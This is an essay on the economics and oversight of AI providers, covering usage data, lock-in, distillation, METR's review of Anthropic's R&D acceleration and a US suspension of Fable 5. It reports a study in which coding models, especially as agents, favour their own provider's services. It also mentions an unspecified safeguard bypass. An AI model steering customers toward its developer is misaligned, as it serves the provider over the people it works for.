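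Menlo Ventures estimates that open models' share of US businesses' tokens rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The difference comes from prices. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, according to 岳, so 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of the spending. Chinese developers' models accounted for 89% of spending on open models, and Kimi alone accounted for 61%.

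A flywheel depends more on share of use than on share of spending, but the developer of an open-weight model may learn little from that use. A bank can run Kimi K3 on its own machines or through an independent hosting company, in which case Moonshot never receives the analyst's corrections. Chinese developers came close to the leading models even though much of the feedback on their models went to other companies or stayed with customers. Either usage data matters less than the flywheel theory implies, or these developers found a substitute for it.

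### Skills and code that tie firms to a provider

A provider can keep customers by making its technology familiar to the people they hire. *Stellar Skills* (Menaguale, 2025) studies an earlier example, Google's November 2015 release of its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, for anyone to use. TensorFlow worked on any cloud but ran especially well on Google's. In a 2024 survey, US developers who knew TensorFlow were about twice as likely to use Google's cloud at work as those who didn't.

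Menaguale also used US job advertisements to track which cloud platforms employers had adopted. After the release, advertisements listing skills in Google's cloud grew faster than before, while growth slowed for Amazon's and Microsoft's. She argues that free software makes a skill easier to learn and workers who have it cheaper to hire, so more firms adopt the platform. She estimates that adoption of Google's cloud rose by 51%.

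The evidence on wages is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Menaguale reports that the extra pay for skills in Google's cloud fell by 84%, from $24,005 to $3,869. But these amounts come from comparing the trends before and after the release as if both applied in January 2012, almost four years before it. If her time variable is in years, the same estimates imply a fall from about $8,600 to $6,300 at the release.

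A bank could become tied to an AI provider in the same way if its engineers, and most of the engineers it could hire, knew only that provider's tools.

AI models can also tie customers to a provider through the code they write. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, define "vertical integration bias" as a model's tendency to favour its own provider's services when comparable alternatives exist. They asked 13 models to write software for 20 jobs, such as storing files or turning speech into text, for which several large technology companies sell a suitable service. They then measured

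bias = share of code using the provider's own services − share among unaffiliated models

The unaffiliated models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known ties to the companies whose services were in the test. Subtracting their share allows for the possibility that a service is just popular. The researchers counted OpenAI's models as affiliated with both OpenAI and Microsoft because the two companies work closely together. In the direct test, a model wrote one piece of code at a time. In the agent test, it used tools to build a ten-file project.

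| Model and test | Used its own provider's services | Unaffiliated models used them | Bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 47.0% | 28.2% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, agent | 71.4% | 32.2% | +39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 27.7% | 27.2% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, agent | 26.8% | 19.9% | +6.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services much more often when working as an agent. GPT-5.4 did not choose Microsoft's and OpenAI's services any more often, but its measured bias rose because the unaffiliated models chose those services less. In the direct test, some models avoided their own provider, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (−4.5 points) and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite (−13.8 points).

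An early choice can also affect the rest of a project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it used Google for 90% of later files that did unrelated jobs. In comparable cases, unaffiliated models that started with Google stayed with it about 45% of the time. Listing alternatives in the prompt removed Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias in the direct test but not in the agent test.

Catal and colleagues stress that these results do not show why the models make such choices. A provider might train its model to favour the provider's own services, or the model might have seen more of its provider's documentation. They tested no Anthropic models and did not measure what it would cost a customer to change services later. But if a bank lets an agent build its lending software and nobody checks these choices, the bank could come to depend on one company for its database and security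 tools as well as its model.

### Providers that enter their customers' markets

Many of the providers' largest customers are companies that build applications on models. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to Windsurf, a maker of programming tools. News reports had said that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder remarked that selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd. Anthropic was by then selling its own programming tool, Claude Code. The episode showed that a provider can hurt a customer by cutting off its access to a model, even if the provider has learned nothing from that customer.

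Menlo Ventures estimates that yearly sales of the AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion between 2025 and 2026. Sales of other companies' coding products grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. These figures imply that the developers' share of combined sales rose from about 23% to 71%.

Anthropic has moved into other customers' markets too. In early 2026 it released a legal add-on that reviews contracts. Law firms also buy software for this work from companies such as Harvey. One of Anthropic's applications came to compete with the main features of the design company Canva, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, which relays reporting by The Information. In November Anthropic launched applications that compete with Google and Microsoft, as Rike and Buchanan noted in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (2026).

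Application companies also worry that providers will keep their best models for themselves. 龙 reports that some investors have warned developers about this. For safety reasons, Anthropic already limits what its Fable model can do for customers in cybersecurity, and providers need not apply such limits in their own products. But refusing to sell to competitors would cost a provider billions of dollars in API revenue and could lead to an antitrust investigation.

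Online retail has a longer record of the same conflict. In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu studied Amazon, which sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers. Over ten months, Amazon began selling about 3% of the products they tracked. It was more likely to choose successful products and less likely to choose those for which sellers had to work hard to build demand. Many affected sellers then stopped trying to grow on Amazon, although customers paid less for shipping.

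Amazon did not need to know how a seller had designed a product or found its customers. It needed to know what was selling, and the same is true of a model provider. Suppose a provider is considering a lending product. Entry pays if

N × s × m > F

N is the number of credit memos customers request each year, s is the share the provider expects to win, m is the profit on each memo and F is the yearly cost of building and selling the product. If F is $20 million, s is 20% and m is $5, the provider should enter if customers request more than 20 million memos a year. It can estimate N with software that sorts requests by task, as OpenAI's researchers did for their study of business use. A contract that bans training on the memos would not prevent the provider from making this estimate.

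A provider that knows what customers want may still build a poor product. The share it can win depends on how well it writes memos, and the analyst's corrections would help it write better ones. Zhu and Liu's finding about effort suggests that markets that depend on hard-won expertise may be safer from entry.

It's also unclear how much providers gain from their private view of demand, since outsiders can see a lot of it. OpenRouter publishes rankings of models and applications, and programming accounted for nearly half of its recent traffic in Demirer and colleagues' data, so anyone could tell that programming tools were selling well. A provider's records would be more useful for finding a market before it became obvious, but there is no public case of a provider choosing a product this way.

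### Customers that limit their use or leave

Some large customers have responded by restricting what they send to providers. Nvidia, Palantir and others have limited which models their employees may use and for which tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Anthropic's retention rule prompted much of the concern, but some companies also object to the collection of usage statistics. Like Palantir, Nvidia has a commercial reason to favour alternatives, because it publishes its own open models.

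Other customers have left to save money. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save several million dollars, according to Taboga. This shows that firms can switch when the price difference is large enough, though a small software company can change its systems more easily than a bank.

A few customers are training their own models. 龙 reports that Harvey and Cursor have both begun to do so to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI. Like Bridgewater, they can keep their users' corrections for their own models. But Cursor did not stay independent of model developers. Taboga reports that an acquisition gave xAI Cursor's data on how programmers work. A company that had chosen Cursor to keep its programmers' corrections away from the large model developers would need to check whether its contract allows xAI to use them.

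The leading providers have kept growing despite these moves. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.5 billion, over fourteen times its revenue a year earlier. But revenue would not show whether providers had lost rare expert corrections, which firms have the strongest reason to withhold.

### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

Knowledge also flows out of the providers when rivals distill their models, since the copy may inherit some of what customers taught the original.

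In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it said had held about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning, tool use and programming. Moonshot released Kimi K3 five months later and reported its best results in the same areas.

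Taboga writes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using Claude's answers to train Kimi K3, and that the question remains unsettled. The timing and the models' similar strengths fit Anthropic's account, but every leading developer was working on those abilities at the time.

Taboga also gives reasons to think that copying has limits. A model that imitates another learns what to do in situations the original reaches, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in T steps is

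1 − (1 − ε)^T

If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% in a 10-step task and 63% in a 100-step task. Providers can hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material for training a copy, and block accounts that make suspicious numbers of requests. But according to 龙, a former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely is basically impossible.

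The formula describes pure imitation, but a developer can start with distillation and then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to recover from errors. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects, so it did not fail at long tasks, whatever method Moonshot used.

Kimi K3 weakens the case for a lasting flywheel whether or not Moonshot copied Claude, as Anthropic alleges. If it did, a rival can obtain much of what a leader has learned from its customers. If it did not, a developer with far fewer business customers came close to the leaders by other means. Which of these is true matters for the future, because providers might find ways to make copying harder.

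### Why market shares cannot isolate usage data

Most of the changes in the market have several possible causes. Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in September 2025. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4.5, which Menlo Ventures credits with starting the rapid growth of AI agents, and Anthropic's share of business spending rose over the following year. That rise could reflect a flywheel, in which data from users improves the model and the better model attracts more users, but it could also reflect more computing power, better researchers or better training methods. The public record does not show whether the new chats contributed anything to Opus 4.5.

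More customers also bring in more money, which a provider can spend on computing power and staff. Its models would then improve as use grew, even if it never trained on any corrections. Growth in use would come before improvements in quality, as it would with a data flywheel.

Computing power can determine which providers win customers even after training. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted to use the model. Such a shortage would limit its market share however good the model was.

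The effects of brand and trust are just as hard to separate from the effect of data. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic earned more from tokens than any competitor in July 2026 despite charging more. Customers may have paid extra because Claude had learned from people like them, or because they found it reliable and their colleagues already used it.

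Market shares may become more informative if the market grows more slowly. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% between September and October 2026, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). At that rate it would grow by about 22% a year, compared with Menlo's estimate of more than fivefold growth over the previous year. With growth that slow, a provider could gain much business only by taking it from rivals, so a rising share would be better evidence that customers were switching.

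xAI's acquisition of Cursor's data offers a more direct test. If the data is valuable, xAI's models should improve faster in programming than in other work, compared with both their own earlier progress and that of rival models. Comparing programming with other work would allow for general increases in xAI's computing power and talent. xAI would still have to disclose how much computing power it had devoted to programming, because a company that buys a programming tool is likely to invest more in programming anyway.

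## From a provider's advantage to concentrated power

A provider can have the best model and still have little power over its customers. Power here means the ability to set terms for others who cannot readily leave. If the bank could move its credit memos to another model in a week, a provider that doubled its prices or loosened its data policy would lose the work. The bank would have to accept much worse terms if moving took a year.

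A provider has economic power when it can raise prices, refuse to sell, or enter a customer's market on terms the customer cannot match. It has informational power when it knows far more about its customers than they know about it or about each other. For example, it can count requests for credit memos from every bank that uses its model, while each bank sees only its own. Political power is influence over public decisions, and a government can also gain power by controlling a provider. A provider might have one of these kinds of power without the others. It could learn a great deal about banks but have no economic power over them, because they can leave.

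### Will providers replace their customers?

Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, describe how usage data could give providers economic power. They compare providers to wasps that lay their eggs inside caterpillars, which the larvae later eat. Their argument has four premises:

1. Providers will acquire their business customers' knowledge. They now promise not to train on it, but they will have strong reasons to change or evade that promise as their market power grows.
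2. This knowledge will make their models more capable and widen the gap between them and open-weight models.
3. The wider gap will make customers more dependent on the providers.
4. Providers will learn enough about particular industries to compete with their own customers there.

Together these form a loop, because dependent customers give providers more market power and so more reason to take their knowledge.

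Providers can change their terms. Anthropic can alter its promises to businesses on 30 days' notice, and in 2025 it reversed the default for personal accounts. For now, though, keeping the promise to businesses is probably worth more than breaking it. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year, and it had discussed spending a little over $1 billion a year on training environments. Even if customers' content replaced that whole budget, losing just over 2% of revenue would cancel the saving. This calculation ignores the cost of serving those customers, and rare knowledge that nobody sells could be worth more than that budget. Providers would also risk less revenue if customers could not leave, but they would first have to gain that market power from something other than customers' knowledge, which the loop does not explain.

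The second premise is the weakest. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in July 2026 without the leading providers' business customers, and no public experiment has shown how much those customers' knowledge would add to a shared model. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that synthetic data reduces the need for real data, and that having the right data matters more than having a lot. But the point about the right data could also support Dinneen and Vagle, since a bank's rare corrections may be exactly that. Unlike a typical flywheel argument, theirs doesn't require one closed provider to pull ahead of the others. The gap between closed and open models could widen even if all the closed providers learned from their customers at the same pace.

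Customers could become dependent even if that gap stayed the same. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, describes how a firm builds connections, fine-tuned models and working routines around one provider, until a rival must be dramatically better to be worth switching to. Fideres adds that AI tools might reverse this if they could convert such material from one provider's system to another's. Meanwhile, some customers stay with providers they distrust. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Semafor that companies must use the leading models to stay competitive, but that sending their knowledge to a provider that might replace them is "very uncomfortable".

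Providers have already begun to compete with some customers. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell software and information to the legal and financial professions, fell significantly after Anthropic released tools for that work in February 2026, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). But Anthropic did not need to train on anyone's content to see that there was a market for Claude Code, because programmers were already using its models to write code. Banks are also harder to replace than software companies, because a provider whose model wrote perfect credit memos would still lack a banking licence and deposits to lend.

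### If models kept learning after release

Continual learning, in which a model's weights change as people use it, would make the first premise more plausible. The closest public example in late 2026 is Cursor's five-hour training cycle, which still works in batches. The leading providers still release numbered versions of their models and add what they remember about a customer to the prompt. Published methods for learning from users' follow-up messages have mostly produced modest gains in small models.

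If a provider applied continual learning to its shared model, the analyst's point about winter stock could reach other banks within hours. If the bank's contract banned training on its content, the bank would miss one of the product's main features, a model that improves with use. The provider could therefore get the bank to give up that protection without breaking any promise.

The provider could instead give each bank a private copy of the model that learns only from that bank. This would keep the analyst's rule away from competitors, but it might make the bank more dependent on the provider. If the bank switched providers, it could take its instructions and test questions but would lose the changes that a year of corrections had made to the closed model's weights.

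Continual learning might not protect the leader from rivals. In Hagiu and Wright's theory, faster learning helps an entrant catch up only if there is a limit to what both firms can learn. Continual learning would therefore help the leader most if it kept models improving past the point where they now level off.

### Money, computing power and other scarce assets

Customers could also strengthen a provider's position just by paying it. The table compares usage data with three other possible causes of concentration.

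| Cause | What customers contribute | Would a ban on training on their content stop it? | What helps rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Prompts, corrections and test sets | Mostly | Hired experts, synthetic tasks, distillation |
| Capital and computing power | Revenue | No | Outside investors |
| Complementary assets | Revenue, and some data and test sets | Only in part | Shared or rented facilities |
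| AI that speeds up AI research | Revenue | No | Access to the leader's models, distillation |

Revenue can create its own feedback loop, because it pays for the computing power behind the next model. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in the first part of 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two providers started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, the faster one would have about three times as much as the other after a year.

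Investors weaken this loop by letting companies spend money they have not yet earned. Brookings reports that OpenAI planned to spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years when its annual revenue was around $20 billion. Such sums also keep most other companies out. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon expected to invest $610 billion in 2026, about three times the 2024 amount. Even Apple chose to use Google's models instead of paying to develop its own.

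Providers also need to recover this investment, which gives them another reason to enter their customers' markets. J.P. Morgan estimated that investors would need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products to earn a 10% return. If competition keeps the price of using a model low, providers have to look for profit in applications. Low model prices can therefore help a bank while putting pressure on the companies that sell it lending software.

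Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, consider a wider set of advantages. They use the economist David Teece's idea of complementary assets, meaning the other things a firm needs in order to profit from an invention. They expected that secrecy and patents would not keep rivals out for long, but that control of these assets would. They list six:

- computing power for training
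- the capacity to run models for customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and ways of measuring performance
- large amounts of non-public training data
- data from users that improves the model

Customers could help supply the last three, since the bank's test questions could serve as a benchmark and its records as training data. The bank's payments could help fund the others, so even a firm that shared no data would add to a provider's lead, though its money would do the same for any other supplier it chose.

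In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues predicted that the leading companies would confine newcomers to building applications, much as smartphone companies do. They were too pessimistic about new model developers, since Moonshot has come close to the leaders, and too optimistic about applications, a market the leaders have now entered in force. Yet Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked computing power, which fits the theory well. Azoulay and colleagues also thought a "rogue" technology giant might keep the market open by giving away its models, and had Meta in mind. Meta has since kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private, and Chinese developers now supply most of the leading open models.

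### AI that speeds up AI research

If a developer's model helps its staff build a better model, which then helps them more, the developer can move ahead without learning anything from customers. The most detailed evidence for such a loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal records and interviewing about 15 of its employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

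METR measured this with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The benchmarks use well-specified tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to work such as judging a loan.

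METR tentatively estimates that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

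Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the figure of 80%. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for training finished models, and a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

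Here labour includes the work that AI does. If Anthropic doubled both labour and computing power, progress would double. Doubling only labour would raise it by 46%, and doubling only computing power by 37%. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half. A rival trying to copy Anthropic could get the same help from AI if its model were equally good, but it would need a lot of money to match Anthropic's experiments.

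Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

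This kind of loop can widen the gap in ability between two developers without lengthening the delay between them. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as a leader six months later, and each one's speed depends only on how good its own model is. The follower will then reach every level six months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. If the leader gains 10 points a year on some scale, the follower is 5 points behind. Once the leader has been gaining 20 points a year for six months, the follower is 10 points behind.

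Customers notice how far a model trails in performance more than how many months it lags. Open models have typically matched closed ones within three to six months. If that delay persisted while progress doubled in speed, the best open model would be about twice as far behind in performance at any moment, and leading providers could charge more. This would produce Dinneen and Vagle's widening gap even if every provider deleted its customers' prompts right after answering them.

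The delay will grow if the leader can buy more computing power, or if it keeps its best model for its own researchers. It will shrink if the leader sells that model to everyone, since its rivals' researchers can then use it too. Providers forbid customers to train competing models with theirs, but the ban is hard to enforce. According to Brookings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that the company does not completely prevent other developers from using its models internally. METR studied only one developer in depth, so its assessment cannot show whether Anthropic is increasing its lead over rivals or they are all speeding up together.

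### When a provider might stop selling access

In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham gives a reason why providers might keep some of their models' work to themselves. He distinguishes models that share existing knowledge from models that create new knowledge. A model that explains standard credit analysis is the first kind, and its provider earns most by selling access to as many people as possible. Suppose instead that a model discovered an early sign that a borrower will default. If only one bank knew the sign, it could avoid bad loans and win good borrowers from its rivals, but if every bank knew it, they would compete most of the gain away by offering lower interest rates.

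Cunningham sketches this with a simple theory in which L people each have one unit of labour and know different ways of making the same product. The best method takes c₁ units of labour per product and the second-best takes c₂. The person with the best method hires everyone else:

- output = L / c₁
- profit = (L − 1) × (1/c₁ − 1/c₂)

If there are 101 people, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, they make 101 products and the owner of the best method earns 50. If everyone learns that method, output stays at 101 and the profit disappears. If someone then discovers a method that needs half a unit of labour per product and keeps it secret, output rises to 202 and the discoverer earns 100.

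New knowledge is therefore worth most to a sole owner. Cunningham expects providers to use such discoveries themselves or license them to chosen partners, instead of selling general access to the models that make them. He quotes a January 2026 prediction by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that providers would use licensing and payment by results to share in the value AI creates in fields such as drug discovery and financial modelling. The search for new knowledge can also justify much more computation. Asking a model about existing knowledge a second time adds little, but a provider might use billions of tokens on one problem if the solution applied widely.

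A provider that did this would have power over firms outside the arrangement, because they could not buy the knowledge at any price. They would be worse off even if they had shared no data. If a model can find the answer by reasoning longer, without new evidence, its provider may need nobody else. But a provider that has made no loans cannot easily test a supposed sign of default, so it would need at least one bank's records, and that bank could ask for a share of the profit.

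Cunningham expected these considerations to dominate AI's effects in 2026, but in business terms they have not yet done so. Anthropic's revenue grew more than fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026 while it sold its models widely. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof for anyone to use, although this is weak evidence because a theorem has no obvious buyer.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Dependence on a few providers also gives power to the governments that can command them. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and gave no details of the national security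 concern. A script that the programmer Willison (2026) had set up to message Fable 5 about once a minute stopped getting answers at 9:59pm.

Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too, but it complied. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers had been without the models for 18 full days.

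The order targeted foreigners, but American customers lost access too, because Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners quickly enough. A bank in London had no say in the decision and was not notified of it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI.

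A single letter had this effect because one company served so many users. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. If the same work had been spread over thirty developers in ten countries, one government would have had to send many letters and could not have reached every developer. The episode also shows that a provider's power over its customers does not give it power over its own government.

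The harm was probably limited, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models still worked. The bank might have had slightly worse memos for 18 days. If a later model were far ahead of the rest, or if an agent built around it ran much of the bank's lending, the same order would do much more damage. Nobody can take back an open-weight model once a bank has downloaded it, but a government could still restrict access to the next version.

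### How capability could spread instead

Many of these dangers depend on the best models staying scarce. In March 2026 Brookings described general models as close to a commodity, with several providers offering similar abilities and quickly copying each other's improvements. In such a market, being cut off by one provider does much less harm because a software company can switch to another provider or an open model. Customers can also run open models on their own machines, which can remove a provider's informational power as well as its economic power.

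Wide access also spreads expertise. Cunningham argues that models that share existing knowledge reduce the extra income people and firms earn from knowing what others do not. This hurts a bank that relied on its specialists' knowledge for income, but it helps smaller lenders compete.

A provider can keep its power over customers even when access to capability is cheap. A small lender may do better work than before and still have to accept new terms if its software won't run on anything else. Falling prices are also most reassuring for abilities that many developers already have. If AI-assisted research speeds up progress, a model that was among the best six months ago will be a poorer substitute for the current leader.

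Some researchers want to reduce dependence by dividing work among many models. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent "judge" models rate what thousands of specialised models do well, and that a "router" then sends each request to the most suitable one. Several of the paper's researchers work at Martian, a routing company. The paper draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is always scattered among many people and that no central planner could collect it all.

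They also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a group of independent judges can be more reliable than any one member. If three models each assess a loan correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. But models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes. If all three were always wrong about the same loans, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

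Routing would make it easier for the bank to leave any one provider, and no single provider would see all the bank's requests. A small developer with an excellent model for seasonal lending could win business without building a general model. But the company that ran the router would see every request and decide where it went, so the bank would need to be able to replace the router as easily as the models.

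## Overseeing a small number of providers

Sending work to many models would make customers less dependent on any one provider, but it would give regulators more developers to watch. Today a government has only a few companies to question if it wants to know what the best models can do or whether a provider keeps its promises to a bank, and those companies hold most of the evidence.

### The case for few firms

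Inspecting an AI developer takes people with rare skills. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which dealt mainly with how much AI was speeding up the company's research, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. At that rate, the same work would take one person about two years for four developers and nearly sixteen years for thirty.

A rule aimed at a developer also affects everyone who uses its models. If someone finds a way to trick a closed model into helping with cyberattacks, the provider can fix the flaw for all its customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fixed version but cannot make anyone install it.

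A few firms could also agree more easily to slow down. Economists have a simple test of whether an agreement among competitors will hold. Suppose n equal firms share an industry's profit as long as they all keep to the agreement. A firm that breaks it takes the whole profit for one period, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Keeping to it pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ, the discount factor, is again the weight a firm gives to next period's profit. Four firms need a δ of at least 0.75, and thirty need about 0.97.

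This is too optimistic for AI, because it assumes that the other firms would notice a breach quickly and could punish it. A developer might train a model in secret for months and get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer punish it. An agreement on pace would therefore need inspectors whom every party trusted.

### What the overseer borrows

The argument against having few providers is that the overseer comes to rely on the companies it oversees for data, expertise and sometimes tools.

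Most of the detailed statistics on how businesses use AI come from the providers. OpenAI used its own records for its study of 1,764 organisations and for its finding that the heaviest users are pulling ahead, and it decided how much of those records to release. Ramp's payments data and OpenRouter's traffic data come from other sources, but they offer little evidence of what models learn from customers' work.

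Having few firms also makes it harder for a regulator to publish data. A regulator of a thousand banks can report an average without exposing any one bank's figure. With only two providers, each could use the average and its own figure to work out the other's. With three or four, a well-informed company could still make a good guess at its rivals' figures.

Expertise is scarce because the providers employ so much of it. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, the British research funding agency, and once advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee complained that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The chair's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs.

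Bank supervisors face some of the same problems, because they too work inside the banks they oversee and depend on the banks' records. But they have a legal right to see those records, a government pays them, and the banks cannot send them away. Depending on a few firms for information is much less dangerous when the law requires those firms to provide it.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

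METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an overseer can do without such powers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions and got more access than it expected. Anthropic showed it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measures of training, and the dates on which models became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model may be helping to build its successor long before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and was not given the chance.

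Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusions, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's conclusion that no bottleneck would prevent a further speed-up therefore rests on analysis that readers cannot see. They can check the trend in benchmark scores, but METR says this was only part of its reasoning.

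The access still revealed something outsiders could not have learned. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

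Bot Mutiny lists several weaknesses that METR disclosed in the arrangement. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

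In October Anthropic went further and gave METR staff access much like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that this access lets outsiders reach informed conclusions about information too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

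Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay also argues that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. The point about authority is more serious, since a larger and more distant METR would still need Anthropic's permission.

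Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might escape human control. Accountants can give a short opinion on confidential books because they already agree on what honest books look like, but an auditor of AI risk has no agreed standard to apply. Researchers can develop one only if they can examine and criticise each other's evidence.

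### Who can demand the rest

Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report in November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the withheld details could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and pointing out that a reason to keep something from the public is not necessarily a reason to keep it from Parliament.

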